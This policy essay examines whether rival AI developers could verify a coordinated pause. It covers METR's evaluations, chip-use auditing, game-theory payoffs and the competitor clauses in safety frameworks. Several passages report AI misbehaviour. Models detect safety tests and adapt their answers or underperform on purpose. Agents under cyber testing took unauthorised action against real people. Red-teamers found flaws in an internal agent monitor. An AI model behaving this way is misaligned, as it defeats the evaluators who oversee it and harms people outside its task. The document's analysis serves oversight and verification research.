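A developer can mislead people with accurate test scores. Suppose it gives its model one try at each question in a biology test, without a web browser or other tools, and the model scores below the threshold. With tools and fifty tries, the model might have easily exceeded the threshold, but the developer can truthfully publish the first score. A checker could catch this only by running the model or reading the complete test records. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, raised a related problem with AI agents in October. An agent is a model plus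 the software around it, known as a harness, and a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

Outsiders can check some safeguards by attacking them. For example, anyone with an account can try to get a released model to explain how to grow a pathogen. But they cannot tell how well a company protects its model weights, or whether it monitors the models its own engineers use.

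### What the companies tell one another

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum said the agreement covered threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to frontier AI.

Companies have less reason to withhold vulnerabilities from each other than to conceal that they have crossed a threshold. If Google finds a kind of prompt that gets past its filters, the same kind may well work on Meta's models, and Google loses very little by passing on the warning. A crossed threshold could count as a capability advance, but the announcement described no duty to report one, and a company that did so would reveal its progress to its rivals.

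The Forum has kept working on information sharing. Its *Publications* page lists a progress update from February 2026 and a brief from 12 May that also covers incident reporting and incident response. Incident reports are valuable, especially after the summer of 2026, but they cover only what has already gone wrong. A model can pass a biological threshold in a secure laboratory without harming anyone, so a company could report every incident promptly and still leave its rivals unaware that it had reached the point at which they had all agreed to stop.

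The most important news about thresholds has come out in public. Rivals did not have to rely on the Forum to learn the news about OpenAI's Astra model or Anthropic's threshold for AI research.

The agreement also relies on members to report what they know. The Forum has no inspectors who could tell whether a silent member has nothing to report or is withholding information. Companies can accept that uncertainty when the subject is a flaw in a filter, but they could hardly base a pause on such an agreement.

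### Tests by outsiders

The Forum published a technical report on third-party assessments in August 2025. Like its other guidance, the report leaves each member to choose its assessors and agree terms with them. The companies have most often used METR, whose reviews of Anthropic best show what an outsider can and can't establish.

METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, and provided more non-public evidence on request. METR thought this was a real improvement on earlier scrutiny, but warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

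The next review found mistakes. Anthropic had concluded in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

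A miscounted survey response is a small error, and there is no sign that it was deliberate, but it shows why someone should check the data behind a summary.

The August 2026 report is a more troubling example. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

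Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on whether the rate of progress has doubled, so the difference between "less than two" and about 1.97 would have mattered a great deal to a rival. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold, which readers could not learn without access to the private report.

Governments also test models, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, which examines some models before release. Government testers don't depend on donors with ties to the industry, and they are used to keeping secrets. But they mainly examine models that developers hand over, so they are poorly placed to notice one that a developer hasn't mentioned.

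Testing dangerous models also carries risks. In August 2026, the British institute reported that agents it was testing for cyber abilities had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing. The pause was surely right, but it left one of the few capable outside testers partly out of action in the same weeks that OpenAI was deciding whether Astra had crossed its highest cyber threshold.

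The external auditors that the White House accord calls for could check testing and safeguards if the companies gave them enough access, but they would also need a standard to audit against. Deutscher mentions one candidate, a framework for AI safety audits that the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large American firms. Those executives are mostly potential customers, who want to know whether a product is safe to use but have no particular reason to care whether its maker has secretly started training the next one.

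### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In October 2026, a month after Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work on those terms. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

According to EconoTimes, six METR employees have desks and company equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain categories agreed in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls within them.

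These terms are better than METR had before. The table compares three of its engagements in 2026.

| Engagement | What METR could examine | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March | Each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and some non-public evidence | Which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but not the wording of its report |
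| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of the report | Everything: it could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| Assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, August–October | Internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and about 15 interviews with staff | Redaction of non-public information, which it used heavily |

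METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of the pilot, which examined whether AI agents working inside the four companies might deliberately cause harm. METR gave each company a private report, then published a joint one. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies had no editorial control over the public version. METR said that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic reviewed their text but redacted nothing, and that they changed none of their conclusions during that review.

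METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), conducted from inside the company, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

So METR could publish the smallest share of its best evidence when it had seen the most. An evaluator who sees only a finished risk report learns few secrets worth redacting, but as access improves, readers have to take more on trust.

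METR concluded that, on tasks with clear instructions, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. METR's main measurement came from Anthropic's own combined index of benchmark scores, on which progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. An outsider trying to choose between the two figures would want to see the redacted evidence.

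METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where information is missing.

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter. Of everything on the agenda, this check was the closest to what a rival would want to know during a pause, which is how the developer is using its chips. Anthropic's October announcement gives compute and training as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish, so rivals should not expect to see such details directly.

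Developers might not need to reveal sensitive details to show that they have kept a promise to pause. An evaluator with full access to a company could publish a single sentence confirming that it had not trained a frontier model since a given date, which would reveal almost nothing about the size of its clusters or how it trains. This seems to be the best argument for embedding evaluators, and Anthropic makes a version of it when it says that embedded evaluators can share conclusions that the company can't support in public. This approach would work for a joint pause only if every participating company had embedded evaluators and the other companies believed them.

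So far, the other companies have granted shorter or narrower access. Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the early 2026 pilot, and METR investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. METR's *Updates* page also describes a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this, which an evaluator based permanently at the company could have done.

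### Whether rivals would believe METR

Karpf had asked who would pay embedded evaluators. METR says that donations have funded it so far, though developers give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they sell model use. It took no payment from Anthropic for the October assessment and used most of the free tokens to analyse data.

Karpf had also predicted that evaluators working beside much better-paid staff would end up applying to join them. Something close to this happened at METR, where one team member discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that member's work.

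*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares METR with an accounting firm, whose auditors generally could not examine a company if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

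Gyges was writing in September, before METR published its assessment. METR has since said publicly that Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence and that Anthropic's models may have crossed a threshold when the company said they had not. A captured evaluator would probably have been less critical. Gyges's worry about staffing looks fair, since METR's team did the work of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks at one of the largest AI companies in the world. Gyges is also right about authority, as METR itself pointed out that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

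*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that industry sceptics think METR's many financial and personal ties to Anthropic make it unacceptable to other companies. Many safety research organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and take money from funders concerned about existential risk. The public may fear that such people would go easy on Anthropic, and competitors such as Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg might also fear that they would be strict with everyone else. For mutual assurance, each company has to trust the evaluators working at other companies as well as at its own.

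Using several evaluators with different backgrounds would help, and Anthropic has moved toward this through its agreements with Accenture and SecureBio. Some people with Washington connections told Axios they were thinking of founding evaluation firms. A law could solve the problem of authority by requiring developers to give evaluators access. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

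### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

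The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a rule about sensitive information while telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. An outsider can't judge whether OpenAI's response was reasonable without seeing what the three shared.

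The effect on other employees may not depend on who was right. An outside evaluator relies on staff to explain which database matters or which result nobody has written up. METR's assessment at Anthropic included about fifteen interviews for this reason. An employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, at least one of them after a dispute about contact with METR, may decide to say as little as possible. Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing with the evaluator, in advance and in writing, what staff may tell it. Anthropic's redaction categories cover what METR may publish, not what staff may tell METR.

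### Models that suspect a test

Honest testers with full access can still get the wrong answer if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. It might avoid misconduct it would otherwise commit, or do badly on purpose at a dangerous task and so appear below a threshold.

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour, and the tests measured alignment, not biological or cyber ability. But a tester who sees such a model behave well can't be sure what it would do if it thought nobody was checking.

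OpenAI also says its newer models can detect safety tests and change their answers. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that small inconsistencies, such as unrealistic data or an odd response from a software tool, can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Testers can build more convincing environments, but they will have to keep improving them as models improve.

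The other remedy is to rely less on tests and more on monitoring models while they run. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. In monitoring, one AI system usually reviews another's actions and the reasoning text the other system writes while planning them. The AI Security Institute found that several of the properties that make this possible were also weakening.

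A shift from testing to monitoring makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's promises. A developer can send a model to a government institute for testing, but it keeps the records of what the model did during months of internal use. Outsiders would need to be inside the company to see those records, so the case for embedded evaluators gets stronger as pre-release tests become less informative.

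### Confirming that training has stopped

Checking that training has halted avoids one problem with checking a model, which may behave differently if it detects a test. The tens of thousands of specialised chips used in frontier training are also hard to hide, because they come from a few suppliers and sit in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. But Favaro and Clark were right that a training run is easier to conceal than a missile silo, because it is difficult to see from outside what the chips are doing.

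A checker could audit a developer's use of chips much as an accountant audits money. The checker would first list all the developer's chips, using sales and delivery records, electricity use and visits to data centres, and then account for their time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day. During a pause, the developer records 1.5 million chip-hours a day spent answering customers and 700,000 idle, which leaves 200,000 a day unexplained. Over 60 days, that is 12 million chip-hours. If the developer's next big training run needs 30 million, it could have finished 40% of the run while claiming to have stopped.

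A checker also has to confirm that the accounts are true, since a developer could label training as serving customers. Chips training one large model together must constantly exchange results to keep it in sync, while groups of chips serving customers can work more or less separately. A device that measured the traffic between groups could detect the difference without reading anyone's data. A checker could also look at whether the weights change, because they keep changing during training but stay the same from day to day when a model is in service.

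In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check which models a developer has trained. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the weights they are working on, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. An inspector could later repeat parts of that training and see whether they lead to the stored snapshots. A developer that had trained a model it didn't declare would have snapshots it couldn't explain. Inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory, because a developer could otherwise cheat by using chips that nobody knew about.

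*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, is the fullest treatment of verification from 2025. It is about agreements between governments, but companies would face most of the same technical problems. The paper describes six ways to check what large numbers of chips are doing. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. The methods are largely independent, so a cheat who defeated one would still have to get past the others.

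Baker and colleagues concluded that governments could eventually verify compliance in this way, but many of the devices did not yet exist or had not been tested against a determined opponent. An ordinary chip's security features may stop a thief but not the chip's owner, who has physical possession and plenty of time to defeat them. The monitoring devices would need to provide evidence that convinces rivals without leaking the developer's secrets, and their makers would need to persuade every party that the devices contained no back door.

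Newer training methods make checking harder. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating attempts at a task, which looks a lot like answering customers' questions. A developer could also spread its work over several sites, or do research in small experiments that resemble ordinary computing.

In the meantime, companies could take the simpler step of letting an embedded evaluator read the records of the software that assigns jobs to their chips. Every large developer has such software, so this would require no new hardware. Cloud companies also keep bills and usage records for the developers that rent from them, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with some of those customers. A secret frontier run would be hard to hide from the engineers who maintained it. None of this would stop a company that was prepared to forge its records and could rely on its staff's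 silence, but it would make cheating much riskier for an ordinary company with thousands of employees, provided those employees felt safe talking.

Pacing would be harder to check than a halt, even if the monitoring hardware worked perfectly. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI's contribution to research. An inspector who counted only chip-hours would therefore have missed a doubling in the speed of progress.

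Monitoring chip use might also fail to show whether Anthropic kept its promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, because the chips could be equally busy either way. Only records of who used the model, and for what, would show whether the company had waited. To check a speed limit on AI development, an evaluator would have to follow the research itself, including how much more each chip-hour achieves than it did six months earlier. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of that kind of progress but could not publish them.

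## When a developer has reason to pause if its rivals promise to

The more a developer could gain by continuing while its rivals pause, the more reliable the checks on a pause must be. A developer that fears its own next model as much as anyone else's would gain little by continuing, so it mainly needs to know that the others will stop. But if a developer expects to win the market, it has a lot to gain, and proof that its rivals had stopped might only make cheating more attractive.

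### Two models of the race

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for each case. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both kept it. In the assurance game, each player wants to keep the agreement as long as the other does, and breaks it only out of fear that the other will.

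Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies as being in a classic prisoner's dilemma, because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. Both conditions also hold in an assurance game. The two games differ in whether a developer would rather pause with its rivals or keep racing while they pause.

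The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better for the developer.

| | All rivals pause | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pauses | 4 | 0 |
| The developer races | 3 (assurance game) or 5 (prisoner's dilemma) | 2 |

Pausing alone is the worst outcome in both games, since the developer loses its place and the danger arrives anyway. Racing alone gives the developer the field to itself, but it might lose control of what it builds. Racing alone is worth only 3 in one game because of that risk, and 5 in the other because the developer values having the field to itself more than it fears losing control.

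*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the view of many people who favour racing as something like a prisoner's dilemma, and disputes it. The paper argues that they may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

OpenAI's leaders have publicly ranked the outcomes the other way. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Taken literally, that puts OpenAI in an assurance game, at least for systems it could not control. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to write the same thing, because it gets its payoff of 5 only if its rivals pause. Rivals can learn more from actions that require a sacrifice. In November, OpenAI's Jakub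 Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss, and Anthropic's chief science officer answered with Anthropic's own curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that labs rarely share such data. The disclosures were a small step, but each gave competitors information they didn't have.

Both games also assume that developers would rather all pause than all race, and some may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two reckless players earn 2 points each per round and two careful players earn only 1, an ordering game theorists call Deadlock. The risk of disaster that reckless players build up turns the game into a dilemma. Over the whole race, careful pairs can expect 59 points each, while reckless pairs can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of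 avoiding disaster. Joint caution is therefore better only if the risk is above about 13% (1 − 59/68). With these numbers, a developer that put the risk at 5% would have no reason to want a joint pause, even a fully verifiable one.

Developers' beliefs about the danger may therefore matter more than anything a forum does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rival superpowers. In its model, when a state comes to see uncontrolled superintelligence as more harmful, the situation can change from one where racing is the only stable outcome to an assurance game, which the paper calls "Trust". If the harm looks great enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. A smaller prize for the winner also makes pausing more likely, as does doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. But racing dominates when the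 two sides are almost level, which is discouraging because AI companies are often only months apart.

### How sure a developer has to be

In the assurance game, let *p* be the chance that all the rivals pause. A developer that pauses gets 4 if they do and 0 if they don't, or 4*p* on average. A developer that races gets 3 if they pause and 2 if they don't, or 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* on average. Pausing is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* is at least 2/3.

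That figure is the chance that all the rivals pause. Suppose there are five, each decides independently, and any one can spoil the pause. If each keeps its promise with probability *q*, the chance that all five do is *q*⁵, which reaches 2/3 only when *q* is about 0.92, and even then one pause in three would fail. If each rival is 90% reliable, the chance that all five pause is 59%, and the developer is better off racing, even though it would prefer a joint pause and each rival will probably keep its word.

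Assuming that companies act independently may overstate how reliable each one needs to be. Companies read the same news and watch each other, and if they tended to keep or break their promises together, the reliability each one needed would drop towards 67%.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing yields 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, while pausing yields 4*p*. Pausing would do at least as well only if *p* were 2 or more. A probability can't exceed 1, so without checks a developer always does better by racing. Even if it were certain that its rivals would pause, it would get 4 by pausing and 5 by cheating.

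Now suppose the rivals do pause, a checker has probability *d* of catching a developer that cheats, and everyone goes back to racing if it is caught. A developer that cheats can expect 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*. If *d* is at least 1/3, this is no more than the 4 it would get by pausing.

Catching one cheat in three sounds achievable, but the figure depends on two generous assumptions. One is that the developer is sure of its rivals. Suppose it has a single rival that might also cheat, and the checker catches half of all cheats:

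- If the developer pauses, it gets 4 when the rival is honest. When the rival cheats, it gets 2 half the time and 0 the other half, so its average is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*.
- If the developer cheats, it gets 3.5 on average against an honest rival and 2 against another cheat, so its average is 3.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 1.5*p*.

Pausing is then at least as good as continuing only if *p* is 2/3 or more, the same threshold as in the assurance game. The checks have removed the developer's own temptation to continue, but it still needs some confidence that its rival will pause.

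The other assumption is that the checker catches a cheating developer before it gains anything. If the developer keeps a lead worth 3 after being caught, its expected payoff from cheating is 5 − 2*d*, so the checker must catch at least half of all cheating developers to remove the temptation. If the lead is worth 4, the checker must catch all of them.

A penalty lowers *T*, the payoff from racing alone. A developer has reason to pause when *p* is at least 2/(6 − *T*). A certain fine of 1.5 would cut *T* from 5 to 3.5 and turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but the developer would still have to be at least 80% sure that its rivals would pause. In October, OpenAI called for collective action by the labs together with government measures that "shift incentives" and "facilitate monitoring". In this model, shifting incentives lowers *T* and facilitating monitoring raises *d*.

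### Leads, repetition and outsiders

In the simple games, all firms are equally capable and choose once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms in the model care only about profits, and firms that also cared about harm to others would be easier to restrain.

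If the danger is low, the only stable outcome is a race. If it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable, as in an assurance game, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If it is high, only pacing is stable.

As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose two firms' profits grow by 8% a year if they race, but by 4% if they pace themselves to match safety research, which moves at half their top speed. Racing adds 4 percentage points of growth, so firms that start level with each other and with safety research do better to pace once racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 4% a year. Faster safety research and more patience about profits both make pacing easier to sustain. But even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race if each firm expects the other to race.

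How developers hold back depends on who is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing outcome, the leader waits while the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. This adds no danger in the meantime, because the risk in their analysis depends only on the most capable model. Roussel and colleagues describe a case they call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard sees a chance to overtake. In either case, a pause that freezes every company in place demands the most from those that are behind, so xAI or Meta might reasonably want different terms than Anthropic would.

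Repetition can give developers a reason to pause even without a regulator. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma repeats every few months, everyone sees a breach after one round, and the others then race permanently. A developer that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, while one that keeps pausing gets 4 each time. Pausing is at least as good as cheating if the developer values each round at least a third as much as the one before it. This only works if there are later rounds, and there might be none if one successful breach is enough to win the race.

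A developer's reason to pause also depends on how soon the others would notice if one of them cheated. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before anyone responds. A pause would therefore require developers to report on the AI models they use internally as well as the ones they sell.

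But a company that broke a public promise to pause could damage its reputation and lose staff and customers. Like a fine, those losses would make it less attractive to continue development while its rivals paused.

Even if every signatory is reliable, a capable outsider can remove the reason to pause. If five signatories were certain to pause but there was a 40% chance that some other company would reach the frontier in the meantime, *p* would be only 0.6. In the assurance game, that is too low for pausing to be a company's best choice. A shorter pause would leave outsiders less time to catch up, so companies might rationally agree to three months when they would refuse a year.

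### Competitor clauses in the safety frameworks

In either game, a developer has a reason not to promise to hold back regardless of what its rivals do. Several companies have written their frameworks to avoid making that promise.

| Developer and date | What rivals do | What the developer may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025, under revision) | One releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may relax its own requirements, on four conditions |
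| Anthropic (July 2026) | None will soon have a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic has one or is about to | It delays as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | All that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | It matches or exceeds their protection, and delays as needed until it can |
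| Anthropic (July 2026) | One adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | It makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Others already offer similar public models with few safeguards | It may judge the extra risk from its own release to be low |
| Meta (2025, since replaced) | Another model already makes the same catastrophe possible | Its own model may no longer meet the definition of critical risk |

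OpenAI's clause is the plainest. The company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" after such a release by a rival. It would first have to rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. The requirements it could adjust include those for High and Critical models, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause immediately drew criticism.

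The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. If a rival already sells a dangerous model without filters, anyone planning to misuse AI can use that model, so OpenAI could truthfully argue that loosening its own filters would add little harm. The next company could then make the same argument. The promise to stay more protective, as worded, may require only slightly stronger safeguards than those of the most careless developer.

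The clause may not survive the rewriting of the framework that OpenAI announced in August.

Google DeepMind and Meta have taken competitors into account less directly, by comparing their models with what is already available. Meta's 2025 framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, put a model in the critical category only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the company's catastrophic scenarios. Meta promised to stop development if it could not mitigate such a risk. But once a rival had released a model that enabled the same scenario, Meta's model would no longer do so uniquely. The duty to stop could then lapse without Meta changing its framework or announcing anything, whereas OpenAI has to acknowledge an adjustment.

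### Anthropic's promise to stop alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That promise had not depended on what its rivals did. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. Second, its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Third, a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models were available by the time such a study ended. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but such unclear evidence was unlikely to do so.

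The other reasons were that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and that Anthropic doubted a company could on its own meet the stricter requirements ahead. It cited RAND's judgement that the highest standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's current policy describes the difficulty as a "collective action problem". The company argues that if responsible developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive made the same point to TIME, as quoted by Semafor, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It gave up its promise because it expected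 rivals to behave badly, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival has already released something.

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay could soon matter. Its policy ties the term "highly capable" to the threshold for automated AI research, and the company announced in November that it had met that threshold. But its promise as leader applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and that evidence seems hard to get with OpenAI and Google so close. Its promise to match careful rivals requires strong evidence about every competitor at that level. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether either promise applies, and it would then have to use its judgement.

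Whether Anthropic's old promise to stop was worth keeping depends partly on which game the companies are in. Suppose Anthropic had only one rival, and that rival fully believed the promise. In an assurance game, the rival would prefer to pause too, because its payoff would be 4 rather than the 3 it would get by continuing, and the promise would have solved the problem. But in a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would continue, because doing so would give it a payoff of 5.

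One firm's promise matters less when there are more companies. If one of a developer's five rivals were certain to pause, the other four would each have to be about 90% reliable instead of 92%. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it was giving up a lot to make everyone else only slightly more confident. But this calculation leaves out the effect of setting an example. Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months.

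### Honest terms or an escape route

The case for competitor clauses is that rivals discount promises they don't believe. If they expect a company to resume training as soon as a competitor pulls ahead, an unconditional pledge to pause reassures them no more than a conditional one, and it leaves them guessing when the company will break it. An openly weaker promise is also better than a strict-sounding one that is easy to meet. Anthropic says it could have kept its old structure by defining the higher safety levels that way, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

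Another defence of a clause that releases everyone after one defection is that it discourages developers from defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma above, checking works because everyone resumes racing once a cheat is caught. A cheat who expected the others to stay paused regardless would have nothing to fear from being caught.

But that threat works only on a developer that values the joint pause. A company that never intended to stop, or thinks the danger is exaggerated, will go ahead anyway, and the clauses then spread its standards to companies that would have been more careful. With several developers in several countries, there is a fair chance that at least one is like this.

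Critics also doubt that the clauses describe the real conditions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such commitments as worthless. They ask why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. An Anthropic board member defended the new flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. The image is an odd choice, since Ulysses had himself tied up because he knew he would want to change course later. The old policy did constrain Anthropic in that way, and the company says it built increasingly accurate filters against chemical and biological misuse to comply with it.

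The critics are right about the danger, but the clauses are not equally bad. They differ most importantly when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is usually the case. Under OpenAI's 2025 wording, its requirements stand until it confirms that a rival has released something dangerous, so it must keep its safeguards while it doesn't know. Anthropic promises to delay only once it has good evidence about its rivals, so without that evidence it is free to continue. OpenAI's arrangement is therefore more useful to a rival deciding whether to pause, even though its clause reads more like an excuse.

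OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds might avoid some of these problems, because rivals would at least know what the others had promised. However, a limit based on loss alone would be easy to get around. Kaplan notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer could use reinforcement learning to make its models much more capable while staying within the limit. Altman and Brockman argue that rules must be shared so that cautious labs are not left behind. But Constantin points out that they don't specify who would check compliance or what would happen if a lab broke the rules, so it's unclear whether the others would still have to obey them.

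## Whether competition law allows rivals to pause together

American competition law probably forbids rival developers from signing an agreement to pause. It allows any of them to pause alone, and it allows them to cooperate on testing and safety standards. A developer's lawyers could therefore advise it not to sign, even if it wants a joint pause and trusts its rivals to keep to it.

### The "Coordinated pausing" scheme

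Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out the most developed plan for a joint pause in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Frontier models undergo tests for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
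4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they have met certain safety thresholds.

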